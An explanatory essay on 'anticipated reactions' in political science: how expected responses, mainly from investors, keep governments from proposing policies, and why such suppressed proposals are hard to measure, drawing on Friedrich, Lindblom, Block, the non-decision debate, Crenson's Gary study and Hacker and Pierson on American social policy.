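# Anticipated reactions: measuring limits on policy that appear as proposals never made

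## What anticipated reactions are

An anticipated reaction is a response that one actor expects from another and adjusts to in advance, so that the response need never happen. The idea comes from political science, where it helps explain why governments do not try some policies that they otherwise would have. Suppose a finance minister has her officials draft a levy on company profits that would raise 400 million a year. She then estimates that several large employers could move their headquarters abroad, which would lose the state 500 million a year in other taxes, so she drops the levy. No company has lobbied her, and none of the employers knows the levy was drafted. The next budget does not mention it, and the parliamentary record contains no dispute between government and business over company taxation that year.

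The employers still shaped that budget. This would be difficult to show, because the usual evidence of political influence (letters, meetings, amendments, votes) does not exist for a levy that nobody proposed. There will be even less evidence when a government is better at foreseeing reactions.

### Friedrich's rule

The political scientist Carl Joachim Friedrich named the phenomenon in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), where "the rule of anticipated reactions" was the last of three hypotheses about power. He meant it to deal with the difficulty of detecting influence. He held that every relation of power mixes constraint with consent, and he suggested visible signs of both, such as frequent killings and large confiscations for constraint, and voluntary donations and enthusiastic parades for consent. Influence is harder to detect because it mostly changes what people do "without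 any outward appearance of change", and apparent agreement hides whatever constraint it contains. Public opinion and parliament, he wrote, leave as little trace on the conduct of government as a courtesan leaves on that of her royal master.

Friedrich's explanation was that people under influence look ahead. When Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, was asked in private how far public opinion affected foreign policy, he could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the Office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe had counted the wrong thing, because the officials discussed almost every day how the public would take one move and how Parliament would take another. They usually guessed right, so they rarely had to change course.

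Friedrich's other example is the British Foreign Secretary Edward Grey, who hesitated in 1914 to make clear where Britain would stand in a European war. Grey believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it was ready to fight beside France and Russia, because the Liberal public would not accept it. The French statesman Raymond Poincaré and others later called this hesitation a major cause of the war. Here too, the reaction Grey expected from the public influenced policy without the public having to act.

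The rule is narrower than its name suggests. Friedrich wrote that where somebody has forced the reversal of a decision, the political context "is likely to be permeated by the influence" of that person or group. This treats one visible retreat as a sign of many adjustments that nobody sees. On this reasoning, the Venezuela dispute is evidence that Parliament and the public constantly influenced the Foreign Office. The inference is plausible, since officials who have had to back down once will remember it. But the rule applies only after a reversal. If officials foresee every reaction correctly, no reversal occurs, and the rule cannot be used to infer influence where anticipation works best. Friedrich could avoid this problem for the Foreign Office only by describing what its officials said among themselves, which outsiders seldom know.

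Friedrich kept the idea for the rest of his career. *Man and His Government* (Friedrich, 1963) includes a chapter titled "Influence and the Rule of Anticipated Reactions", between chapters on rulership and political authority.

### Threats, vetoes and persuasion

Anticipated reactions differ from explicit threats, vetoes and persuasion. Had the chairman of one of those employers told the minister that he would move to Dublin if the levy passed, he would have made a threat, and a letter or diary entry might survive to prove it. A veto is a recognised right to stop a proposal that somebody has already made, as when a president refuses to sign a bill. The employers have no such right, and the minister has proposed nothing for them to stop. Persuasion changes what she wants. If an economist convinced her that taxes on profits are bad policy even where every firm stays put, she would drop the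 levy because she no longer believed in it.

In practice, anticipated reactions can be hard to separate from persuasion and threats. A lobbyist who shows the minister how many firms left a neighbouring country is persuading her about how firms would react, not about the merits of the levy. A threat made to her predecessor ten years ago may still deter her, though nobody has repeated it. A useful test is whether she would go ahead if she learned that no firm would respond. She would if she had held back for fear of departures, but not if the economist had convinced her to reject the levy on its merits.

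A policy that a government did not propose, for whatever reason, is a *non-event*. Most non-events are of no interest. If no minister has ever proposed a tax on umbrellas, it is probably because no minister wanted one. A *suppressed proposal* is a policy that the government would have proposed had it not feared the reaction, such as the minister's levy. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used a related term, the non-decision, for keeping a demand off the agenda before it reaches a decision.

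*Policy space* is the set of policies that a government could adopt without a reaction bad enough to make it regret them. It depends on how other people would actually react, whereas a suppressed proposal depends on how the government thinks they would react, and the government can be wrong. Suppose that only one employer would really have left, at a cost of 200 million a year. The levy would then have left the state 200 million better off, so it lay inside the policy space and the minister suppressed it by mistake. A bolder colleague may make the opposite mistake by bringing in a levy, losing 500 million and repealing it within the year. His levy lay outside the policy space, and its repeal is the sort of reversal from which Friedrich's rule begins. A count of suppressed proposals, if anyone could make one, would therefore measure what governments fear and not necessarily how much policy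 space they have.

Writers on how business limits government usually separate *instrumental power* from *structural power*. Instrumental power is influence that an actor exerts through deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donations or access to officials. A trade association uses it when it gives money to the governing party and then asks for a lower tax rate. Structural power comes from other people's dependence on what an actor supplies, and it requires no lobbying. The employers in the example had it because the state needed their taxes and the jobs they provided.

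Structural power usually takes effect through anticipated reactions, but instrumental power can too. A minister may drop a levy because she expects the trade association to pay for a hostile advertising campaign, which would be a use of instrumental power. Firms commonly have both kinds of power at once. A lobbyist, for example, gets a hearing partly because his employer could move elsewhere.

### Why private investment is the standard case

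The officials Friedrich described feared the reactions of Parliament and the public. Around 1980, two American scholars explained how governments come to fear investors instead, and states that depend on private investment have become the standard example of anticipated reactions.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought the familiar contrast in which markets disperse power and politics concentrates it was partly true but seriously exaggerated, according to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books. His phrase "the privileged position of business" dates from 1977. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* uses it to explain the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory.

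The political theorist Colin Farrelly summarises Lindblom's 1982 article "The Market as Prison" in a blog post, *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007). In his summary, the argument rests on the fact that markets work by inducement. A government cannot order people to invest, hire more workers or cut their prices, so it has to make these things worth their while. Many reforms make them less worthwhile, and so bring on unemployment or a sluggish economy as an automatic punishment, which nobody needs to intend. Farrelly argues that no party would double the minimum wage overnight or impose the strictest possible environmental rules, although some voters might like both, because the expected punishment outweighs the benefit. For Lindblom, this represses change without wholly stopping it. He also holds that no democratic nation state has arisen without a market system, yet no market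 society can become fully democratic.

Investors and employers are more certain to punish an overnight doubling of the minimum wage than a rise of a few per cent. For increases between the two, officials have to estimate the response. The market, which Lindblom compared to a prison, may limit policy less than they think.

The sociologist Fred Block gave a more detailed account of the mechanism in an essay that Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* reprints with a 2020 epilogue. The essay first appeared in the journal *Socialist Revolution* in 1977, according to Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Doesn’t Rule* (2021). Block was a Marxist arguing against other Marxists who saw the state as a tool of a class that knew what it wanted. He thought that capitalists mostly attend to their own profits and have no plan for society, so he had to explain why governments so rarely act against them.

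Block argues that the people who run the state, whatever their ideology, need a reasonable level of economic activity. A slump cuts the revenue the state can raise through taxes and loans, and voters turn on a government that presides over unemployment and shortages. Because private investors largely decide how much activity there is, they collectively hold what Block calls "a veto over state policies". This is a looser sense of the word than a president's refusal to sign a bill, because nobody casts the veto. Investment does not take place, and officials who foresee this avoid the measures that would cause it.

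Investors also don't have to agree on anything. Each firm considers the price of labour and the size of its market, as well as whether taxes will rise, whether society is stable and whether officials will interfere. Block calls the sum of these judgements business confidence. It includes the judgements of foreign banks and currency traders as well as domestic firms. It reflects short-term concerns, so it may fall even when a government proposes a reform that would help business in the long run. Block uses this to answer the charge that the veto he describes is just rule by capitalists under another name, since the constraint does not express a common will and firms may suffer from it too.

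Block illustrates the point with a left-of-centre government that wins an election and presses on with large reforms. Traders expect inflation and sell the currency. Firms raise prices to protect their profits, the trade balance worsens, and money leaves the country. The government imposes controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange, which frighten domestic firms into investing less. Unemployment rises, the government's popularity collapses, and it loses office or the army removes it. Block claims that all this can happen without any capitalist deciding to act politically. He considers lobbying and campaign money secondary, and he calls conspiracies against such a government "basically superfluous".

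Block's story is a composite, drawn partly from Chile under Salvador Allende. He concedes that such episodes usually include a hostile press and "even some conspiratorial activity", so a case like Chile cannot by itself establish that economic pressure would have been enough without them. The story is also about governments that went ahead, whereas anticipation concerns governments that foresee this sequence and never start it. Block's epilogue is more useful on that. He writes there that newly elected leaders of the left ordinarily appoint people with conventional financial experience to calm the markets, and that even Nelson Mandela had to assure business that he would not carry out radical reforms long promised by his party, the African National Congress. A dropped promise at least shows that somebody once wanted the policy, though not whether fear was the reason for giving it up.

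Block saw that he had to explain why the state grew throughout the twentieth century if investors could prevent its expansion. He replied that officials also fear popular anger that could endanger their rule, and they know that a larger state gives them more power. They therefore often make concessions, but shape them to offend investors as little as possible. He added that investors' veto weakens in wartime, deep depressions and postwar reconstruction, when private investment is already low or matters less.

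The New Deal is Block's main example. Franklin Roosevelt could appoint his friend and neighbour Henry Morgenthau as Treasury Secretary, though Morgenthau did not come from finance, and could take the United States off the gold standard. Block argues that leaving gold would have set off massive capital flight in ordinary times, but that in 1933 investors had nowhere safer to go. If he is right, policy space can widen or narrow within a few years, even if the constitution and the governing party's beliefs stay the same, because it depends on how badly the government needs investors and where else they could put their money.

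### Why a constraint need not be bad

Anticipated reactions are not bad in themselves, because they can stop foolish policies, including popular ones. A government that would like to print money to pay for its election promises may hold back because it expects traders to sell the currency, and its citizens may be better off as a result. Farrelly, who accepts most of Lindblom's diagnosis, thinks a just society will sometimes abandon a reform when the punishment would outweigh the gain. He doubts that anyone can weigh the two precisely, though, since the gains and harms fall on different people and are often of different kinds. The source of a reaction also doesn't determine whether its influence is good. Voters restrain ministers in the same way, and most people would call that accountability, yet Friedrich thought the influence of Parliament and the public in Grey's case had been "of the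 most fatal sort".

States may come to depend on AI-run production (goods, services or administration produced mainly by AI systems) that people could not quickly take over. Their governments might then avoid proposing some policies for fear of losing that supply, and the record would show no more of this than the minister's budget does.

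## Why unmade proposals are hard to count

Suppose a government has ten possible reforms, whose values to it, *b*, are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, in whatever unit it uses to weigh money, votes and principle. Somebody would react badly to each reform, and the government expects to lose *c* as a result, which for simplicity is the same for all ten. It proposes a reform when *b* is greater than *c*, and otherwise never mentions it.

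When *c* is 3, the government proposes the seven reforms worth 4 to 10. The other three are suppressed proposals. When *c* is 8, it proposes only the two worth 9 and 10 and suppresses the other eight.

In the next case, *c* is 3 again, but the government has become less keen on reform in general, perhaps because a new finance minister has persuaded her colleagues that the state already does too much. Every reform is worth 5 less to the government than before, so the reforms that were worth 10, 9 and 8 are now worth 5, 4 and 3. The government proposes the first two, the same two it proposed when it feared a reaction costing 8. The table adds a government that fears no reaction but values reform even less.

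| Government | Proposed | Suppressed | Not wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a cost of 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Expects a cost of 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Expects a cost of 3, values every reform 5 less | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Expects no cost, values every reform 8 less | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The governments in the last three rows all introduce the same two bills and never mention the same eight reforms. This is *observational equivalence*, in which different causes produce the same visible record. A researcher who saw the number of bills drop from seven to two, and concluded that business had gained more influence over policy, would be right about only one of the three.

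If the worth of every reform falls by *d*, the government proposes the reforms whose original worth was more than *c* + *d*. In the last three rows that sum is 8 + 0, 3 + 5 and 0 + 8. She can estimate the sum from the bills, but not *c* and *d* separately. With a thousand reforms instead of ten, she could estimate the sum very precisely, but she still would not know whether fear or indifference had produced it.

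The same problem arises outside government when people obey orders. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man halts. He may have been afraid of the gun, or he may be a trained soldier who thinks people should obey sentries, in which case he would have stopped for an unarmed one. An onlooker would see the same thing either way. The political theorist Brian Barry made a related distinction between power and luck, which *Power and Luck* (2012) discusses. For Barry, power is the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, and luck is getting what you want when it would have happened without you. In the third row, employers who dislike all ten reforms have power over three of them and are lucky about five.

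In the model, the researcher also knows there were ten reforms. In practice she sees two bills and has no list of the others. Investors would also react more strongly to a tax on profits than to a new national park, so the missing bills could easily be the ones the government wanted most.

### Why clashes are a poor measure

A count of open fights between business and government leaves out proposals that a government never made because it expected business to oppose them. If business constrains government, business should sometimes force a government to back down from something it has tried, and a researcher can count those cases.

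A clash here means that a government proposes a reform and then withdraws it because the reaction costs at least as much as the reform is worth. Suppose the reaction will cost 8 but an inexperienced government expects 3. It proposes seven reforms, keeps the two worth 9 and 10, and withdraws the five worth 4 to 8, which makes five clashes. The following year it expects 8, proposes only the reforms worth 9 and 10, and withdraws neither, so there are no clashes. If the cost then rises to 9 and the government foresees this, it proposes only the reform worth 10, again without a clash. A journalist covering those years might well write that relations between government and business had improved.

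The number of clashes depends on how far a government misjudges the reaction, not on the size of the constraint. Suppose a government always underestimates the cost of the reaction by 2. If the true cost is 3, it expects 1, proposes nine reforms and has to withdraw two, so seven survive. If the true cost is 8, it expects 6, proposes four and again has to withdraw two, so only two survive.

Only some mistakes lead to clashes. A government that expects a cost of 5 when the truth is 3 will hold back the reforms worth 4 and 5 for no reason, and no clash will reveal the error. Bachrach and Baratz mention this possibility in a footnote as a "rule of misanticipated reactions", in which someone grudgingly conforms to what he thinks another person wants, then finds out that he misread the other person or that no punishment was coming. A government that has dropped a reform may never find out, whereas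 a rash government is corrected by the clash it provokes, so mistakes of caution probably last longer.

The side that reacts can also misjudge. Bachrach and Baratz call the use of a sanction "an admission of defeat", because the threat was supposed to make it unnecessary. Their example is President Truman's dismissal of General MacArthur in 1951. By dismissing him, Truman conceded that he could not get MacArthur to go along with a negotiated end to the Korean War. They add that a punishment that fails on its target may still frighten others, so someone may carry one out for that reason. An employer might leave the country at a loss to make the next government more careful. Governments also sometimes introduce a bill that they know will fail so that their voters can see who stopped it. Such clashes involve no misjudgement, so a count would have to leave them out.

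Counting successful proposals is no better. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a president who sends Congress only bills that most members will like can see every one become law without necessarily having any power over Congress.

### The dispute over non-decisions

American political scientists argued about these problems at length in the 1960s, while trying to establish who ran the country's cities. Robert Dahl had defined power in *The Concept of Power* (Dahl, 1957) as a relation between people, precisely enough to rank United States senators by their power over foreign policy or tax legislation. His intuitive version was that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can make the second act differently than he otherwise would. Lukes (2021) quotes this version in *Power: A Radical View*, first published in 1974.

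The definition would cover the minister who drops a levy, since she would otherwise have proposed it, but Dahl's test for who has power would not. In 1958 he wrote that to show a ruling elite exists, one must find key political decisions on which the elite wants something different from any other likely group, and show that the elite regularly gets its way. He was criticizing the sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter, who had described small elites running the United States and Atlanta. The sociologist William Domhoff, a critic of Dahl, quotes him calling it "a remarkable and indeed astounding fact" that neither had seriously tried to examine an array of specific cases.

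Dahl applied this approach to New Haven in *Who Governs?* (1961). For each decision in three areas (urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations), he recorded who had started a proposal that passed, who had vetoed a proposal, and who had made a proposal that failed. He then ranked people by their share of the successes. If he had applied this method to the government that fears a cost of 8, he would have recorded two proposals and two successes. The employers who prevented the other eight proposals would not have appeared in his tables.

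Dahl had a good reason to insist on studying decisions, though. He wanted claims that could turn out to be false, and he thought decisions could provide them. A theory of hidden power can survive any evidence. If the visible leaders of a city do not form an elite, somebody can say that hidden leaders stand behind them, and if those do not form an elite either, that still others stand behind them. A theory of anticipated reactions can have the same problem. When a government proposes nothing that business dislikes, the theorist can say that it is afraid, and when it does propose something, that business cannot have minded very much.

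Bachrach and Baratz argued that studying decisions covers only half of power. The other half, which they called nondecision-making, consists of limiting decisions to "safe" issues, so that certain grievances never become issues that anyone has to decide. They expected the objection that nobody can observe a nondecision because it is a non-event. They accepted this, but said that a researcher can observe the grievance and the values, customs and institutions that suppress it.

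Their best illustration comes from a study of a small town, "Springdale", by Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman. The town's school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled its business by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. Vidich and Bensman could detect this anticipated reaction because they knew what the administrators wanted, which in the model means that they had direct evidence of *b*.

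By 1970, Bachrach and Baratz required such evidence in *Power and Poverty*. Lukes reports their position that an observer who finds no conflict, open or hidden, must presume that people agree, and that if everybody seems to accept the status quo, nobody can determine empirically whether the agreement is genuine. They suggested leaving that question to a philosopher. Lukes thinks they gave up too early, since people may have no grievance precisely because somebody has shaped what they want. The requirement is less of a problem for anticipated reactions, because a minister who drops a levy out of fear does have a grievance. But it may exist only in her head, and shared beliefs could also explain her silence.

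Nelson Polsby, a former student of Dahl's, pressed the objection about non-events. Infinitely many things do not happen in any city in any year. A researcher has to choose which of them to explain, and if she chooses according to what she thinks people ought to have demanded, her politics will determine her conclusions. Polsby had already objected to scholars who assign "real" interests to a class, because they can then dismiss any contrary evidence by saying the class is mistaken about its own interests.

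Raymond Wolfinger, who also studied New Haven politics, thought the idea of non-decisions was useless in practice. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), he argued that it rests on unrealistic assumptions about political life, that the data it needs are hard or impossible to get, and that even the available data do not support sensible conclusions about who has power. *Power and Poverty* defines a non-decision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's interests, and Wolfinger remarked that on this definition the decision-maker makes one every time he wins. In Baltimore, the book counts conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and a business association's warm support for racial integration as non-decisions, so the term seems to cover almost anything such an association could do.

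Wolfinger and his opponents also disagreed about New Haven's Citizens Action Commission, a group of prominent residents that Mayor Richard Lee had set up to back his urban renewal programme. The commission did not object to Lee's proposals, which Dahl took as a sign that it had little power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might equally have been so powerful, or have represented people so powerful, that Lee never proposed anything it would object to. Wolfinger answered that the lack of objections was only part of Dahl's evidence, and that by the early 1960s people in New Haven regarded the commission as under the mayor's control. He also pointed to the programme's size, which by one measure was about 790 dollars per resident in 1966, compared with an average of about 54 for all cities.

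The scale of the renewal makes it hard to believe that Lee was timid about it, but it is weaker evidence of what kinds of renewal he avoided. Businessmen generally like having their city centres rebuilt, so a mayor could have spent a great deal of money without ever proposing anything they might oppose.

Wolfinger himself supplied some of the best evidence that anticipated reactions are real. He said he saw firsthand, while watching Mayor Lee and his chief lieutenants, that Lee worried constantly about the next election. He also cites a study of Seattle in which most of the leading businessmen favoured a right-to-work law (a ban on contracts that require workers to join or pay a union) but were afraid to support it in public, and the measure lost. Businessmen, too, can stay silent because they fear a reaction, and a researcher who looked only at politicians holding back for fear of business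 would miss this.

### Frey's reply: expect the event first

Frederick Frey, who took neither side, made the most useful contribution. His *Comment* (1971), a response printed alongside Wolfinger's article, divides the study of a non-event into two steps. The researcher first establishes that somebody could have been expected to try to influence policy, and then looks for whatever prevented the attempt. The first step rules out most of Polsby's infinity of non-events, including the umbrella tax that no minister wanted. But if the governing party had spent ten years promising a levy on profits, the treasury was short of money and three similar countries had one, the levy's absence from the budget would need explaining.

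Frey noted that the political scientist Andrew McFarland had reached much the same view. McFarland thought a researcher could justify the expectation either by stating her assumptions about how people behave or by comparing places. Matthew Crenson used comparison to study why some American cities ignored their air pollution. In his *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* (1971), Wolfinger still called Bachrach and Baratz's research procedures unsatisfactory and said that Frey agreed, but he credited Frey with rescuing the idea of non-decisions from ideology.

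Frey's two steps correspond to the two unknowns in the model. Expecting the proposal means claiming that *b* was high, and finding what prevented it means claiming that *c* was even higher. Neither claim follows from the other. The promised levy may be missing because the party stopped believing in it, in which case the researcher's expectation was wrong and the government was not afraid. Calling the levy a suppressed proposal is a claim about what the minister would have done in a situation that did not arise. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, treats such claims as an alternative to comparing actual cases that political scientists often use when they have few cases. Comparison can also mislead, because if the governments of the three similar countries fear the same employers, none of them will have the levy either, and its absence will look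 normal.

### Simon: watch while expectations are wrong

In "Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power" (1953), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon treated influence as a causal relation that runs mainly one way. To find out whether A influences B, an observer checks whether B's behaviour changes when A's does. Anticipation undermines this test because B responds to what he expects A to do later. Once B's expectations are accurate, he complies and A does nothing, so the observer sees no action by A that could have caused B's behaviour.

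Simon's solution was to observe the system while expectations are still mistaken. In the earlier example, the government expects a cost of 3 when the true cost is 8. It proposes seven reforms in its first year, so the researcher knows that it wanted them and had not lost interest. She then sees the reaction, the five withdrawals and the shorter list in the second year, and can tell who adjusted to whom. If she knows roughly what each reform was worth, she can also place the cost of the reaction between the value of the best reform that failed and that of the worst that survived. She can therefore separate *c* from *d*, which she could not do if the government had anticipated the reaction accurately.

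This gives a better reason for Friedrich's attention to the one time that public opinion forced the British Foreign Office to change course. But the method requires a mistake large enough to notice, and the researcher has to know that it was a mistake and not a change in circumstances. Governments with experienced officials and long memories provide the least evidence, and they may be the most constrained. The governments that do blunder may not be typical. A party that has never held office may misjudge investors and also frighten them more than its rivals would, so that the reaction it provokes is stronger than the one other governments would face.

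The mistake can also change what it is used to measure, because a clash alters what the parties expect and the estimate begins to go out of date. Bachrach and Baratz observe that a punishment may prove much milder than expected, like a child's temporary loss of a favourite toy, and so encourage more defiance. It may also harden people against whoever inflicted it, as when resistance stiffened after the Nazis shot hostages in occupied countries.

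### Nagel: power as the effect of preferences

Jack Nagel instead proposed changing the definition, and in *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975) he defined a power relation as an actual or potential causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. The actor does not have to do anything, so employers have power over the profits levy if the minister would have acted differently had their preferences been different, even if they never wrote to her.

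The definition separates cases that look identical in the record. If employers stopped minding any of the ten reforms, *c* would fall to zero. The government that feared a cost of 8 would go from two proposals to ten. The one that feared a cost of 3 and had changed its mind would go from two to five, and the one that feared nothing would stay at two. Nagel's measure of the employers' power would therefore be eight, three and zero reforms, as in the table's "suppressed" column.

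Some voting theorists would object to including preferences in a measure of power, because they think power lies only in the moves the rules allow a player. But *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* argues that players act on what they know or suspect about one another's preferences, so the moves alone cannot determine how much power anyone has. The levy case supports this argument. The employers are free to leave the country every year, but the minister holds back this year because she suspects they would want to leave.

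To use the definition, a researcher needs employers' preferences to vary while everything else stays much the same, which rarely happens. Companies have disliked taxes on profits for as long as such taxes have existed, and a researcher can't measure the effect of a preference that never varies. Employers will also have expressed no opinion of a levy that nobody announced, so the researcher would have to infer their preferences from what they said about other taxes, or ask them. Their answers may reflect what they think they can get rather than what they want. When their preferences do change, the cause often affects the minister too. In a recession, employers may become more hostile to new taxes just as the minister comes to doubt them for her own reasons, so their views will move together even if she does not fear anyone's reaction.

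Nagel's definition also does not distinguish between the ways a preference can take effect. Employers have power by his definition whether they get the levy dropped by paying for a newspaper campaign or the minister drops it after merely imagining their departure. The definition also fits badly with the mechanism Block and Lindblom described, in which investors punish a reform without intending to. Currency traders who expect land reform to cause inflation will sell the currency even if they have no opinion about who owns the land. Changing their opinion of land reform would make no difference, so by Nagel's definition they have no power over it, although the government dropped it because of what they would do. A researcher could save the definition by counting their preference for making money, but would then have to compare them with traders who did not care about making money, who would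 be even harder to find than employers who liked paying tax.

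## Comparing places and times where the threat differs

A researcher who sees only one government's bills cannot tell whether fear or indifference explains the missing ones, but comparing two governments may help. She looks for places or periods where politicians want much the same things but fear different reactions, and attributes the difference in what they propose to the difference in fear. In the model of ten reforms, this requires *c*, the expected harm from the reaction, to vary while *d*, the loss of interest in reform, changes by the same amount everywhere.

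Suppose countries A and B both start with *c* at 3 and *d* at 0, so each proposes seven reforms. A then removes its controls on taking money abroad, which raises *c* there to 8. Over the same years a fashion for smaller government spreads through both countries and makes every reform worth 1 less. A now proposes only the reform worth 10, while B proposes the six worth 5 to 10. A has lost six proposals, but B's loss of one suggests that the fashion would have cost A one of them anyway:

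effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = (1 − 7) − (6 − 7) = −5

Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*. B is the comparative baseline, and the answer matches the rise in *c* from 3 to 8.

The subtraction works only if A's enthusiasm for reform would have changed as B's did, an assumption known as parallel trends. Suppose a new conservative government removed A's controls and valued every reform 3 less than its predecessor did, while *c* rose only to 6. A would still propose one reform and the formula would still give −5, although fear would account for only three of the five. This is a realistic worry because countries often open their borders to capital when their politicians have turned against intervention. Researchers usually check that A and B moved together in earlier years, which helps but cannot prove that they would have continued to.

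The standard method also assumes that nobody responds before the change happens, which is a problem in a study of anticipation. If A's government knew a year ahead that the controls would end, it might already have cut its list from seven reforms to two. A researcher who used that year as "before" would calculate (1 − 2) − (6 − 7) = 0 and conclude that the controls made no difference. The baseline has to come from before the government learned of the change.

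B must also be unaffected by what happens in A. If firms leaving A settle in B, B's government may become bolder, and the comparison will overstate the fear in A. The comparison will understate that fear if B's ministers see A's currency collapse and become afraid too. The formula measures only a difference in fear, so it gives zero when the same threat grows equally everywhere. The comparison works best when something exposes some governments to the threat but not others, as investment treaties do when they let foreign firms claim compensation from the states that signed them.

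Often no single country resembles A closely enough to serve as B. *Synthetic control* builds a substitute from several unaffected countries. The researcher gives them non-negative weights that add up to one, chosen so that their weighted average follows A's proposals as closely as possible in the years before the change. She then compares A with that average afterwards. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, using a substitute that was about 85 per cent Catalonia and 15 per cent Madrid. To judge whether a gap might be chance, the researcher repeats the exercise for each unaffected country as if the change had happened there, and checks whether A's gap is unusually large. Weighting cannot correct for another event that affected only A at the same time, such as an election.

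### Gary and East Chicago

When Wolfinger dismissed the idea of non-decisions in 1971, he wrote that no scholar had yet done empirical research explicitly on them. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* came out the same year. Crenson wanted to know why many American cities with filthy air had never made it a political issue. He compared Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring Indiana steel towns with similarly dirty air, although Gary had about three times as many people. East Chicago passed an air pollution control ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

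Crenson attributed the difference partly to the dominance of U.S. Steel in Gary, which the company had founded in 1906, whereas several steel companies shared East Chicago. U.S. Steel did not campaign against clean air. Campaigners in Gary complained that its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing for or against a law, leaving the campaigners with nobody to fight. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power was enough to delay the issue and also influenced the ordinance Gary eventually passed, although the company had taken no action on it.

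The two cities differed in other ways too. Gary had the stronger party organisation, and Crenson thought party machines tended to neglect pollution because clean air gave them no favours to hand out. He therefore used interviews with leaders in 51 cities, which the National Opinion Research Center had helped to collect, and found that pollution was less likely to be a political issue where industry had a reputation for power.

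Officials act on what they believe a company would do, so a company's reputation for power is close to the right thing to measure when studying anticipated reactions. Reputation can still differ from actual power. The researcher whom Wolfinger cites on Seattle also identified the city's leading businessmen by reputation, and they lost the vote on the right-to-work law. In Crenson's survey, however, the answers may depend on the outcome, because leaders who have never seen anyone challenge the local factory may call it powerful for that reason.

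The more serious objection is that people in Gary may have known that clean air could mean fewer jobs and decided against it. Lukes, who admired the study, thought it reasonable to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, but only if the alternative did not mean more unemployment. Gary depended on one steelworks, so the dispute is mostly about whether that condition held. Even so, if residents wanted the ordinance but kept quiet because they thought U.S. Steel would cut jobs, they were anticipating a reaction, and the ordinance was a suppressed proposal. They were indifferent in the relevant sense only if they would have kept quiet even with their jobs guaranteed. Crenson's comparison cannot settle whether residents were indifferent or afraid. It also cannot show what Gary was like without U.S. Steel, because the company had dominated the city from the start.

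### American states before and after the New Deal

The threat did change over time in the early history of American social policy. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, use this history to answer an old objection to Lindblom, that a constant threat cannot explain why market economies have adopted very different policies. They reply that the threat varies with how easily firms can move, and firms can move between American states much more easily than between countries. Until the 1930s the states made most social policy, so a legislature that taxed its employers had to worry about losing them to a neighboring state.

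Before 1929, reforms that raised few costs for firms competing across state lines tended to pass, while others tended to fail or pass in a weak form.

| Reform | Burden on firms facing out-of-state rivals | Result before the Depression |
|---|---|---|
| Workmen's compensation | Small, and most employers wanted it | Spread rapidly from 1910 |
| Pensions for mothers | Small | Spread rapidly, with low benefits |
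| Limits on women's working hours | Small for most firms | 41 states by 1921 |
| Minimum wages for women | Large in industrial states | 15 states and the District of Columbia, mostly not industrial |
| Old-age pensions | Potentially large, through taxes | Six states, with counties free to opt out |
| Old-age, health and unemployment insurance | Large | No state |

The old-age pensions were so limited that only about 1,000 people in the country received one in 1929. In the industrial Midwest and Northeast, only Massachusetts passed a minimum wage for women, and the state relied on publicity to enforce it.

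Americans' dislike of government, which would be a difference in *d*, could explain this pattern, but Hacker and Pierson point out that the same states spent freely on other things. State and local spending on schools and roads grew roughly ninefold between 1902 and 1927, while the share going to public welfare fell from 3.3 to 1.9 per cent. Legislators were evidently willing to tax and spend where the money would attract business. Places at some distance from the national market were also bolder. Montana, which had hardly any industry, was the only state where most counties adopted the optional pensions.

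The most direct evidence that states wanted more regulation than they passed is that they tried to act together. Reformers drafted model statutes for many states to adopt at once, and states tried to negotiate compacts on social regulation. These efforts mostly failed because each state had its own legislative calendar and interests, and Southern states hoped to attract firms with low wages. States would not have gone to that trouble for policies they did not want, so the attempts are evidence of suppressed proposals that would not appear in a count of each state's laws.

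The table records laws, not proposals, and many of the missing laws were proposed but failed after employers openly fought them. Some of the difference between industrial and rural states may therefore come from lobbying, which is instrumental power, rather than from fear of firms leaving. American Federation of Labor unions in the industrial states also usually opposed minimum wages for women, so a legislator there who voted against one may have been responding to the unions.

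The Depression then moved social policy to Washington. The Social Security Act of 1935 created national old-age insurance and pushed every state into unemployment insurance. A firm could avoid a state's taxes by moving to another state, but it would have to leave the country to avoid a federal tax. Hacker and Pierson conclude that the move deprived business of much of its structural power and left employers to rely on lobbying in a hostile political climate.

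The Depression also changed what people wanted, so comparing Congress before and after 1929 cannot isolate the effect of the move. By 1933 a third of American workers had no job. Unions grew, and the Townsend movement campaigned for old-age pensions. After the 1932 election the Democrats held the House by 311 seats to 116, replacing a Republican majority that had been close to business and hostile to social legislation. Private investment had already collapsed, which weakened the threat to withhold it, for the same reason Block gave in discussing the gold standard. In the model's terms, policymakers in Washington came to value reform more and fear the reaction less within about three years.

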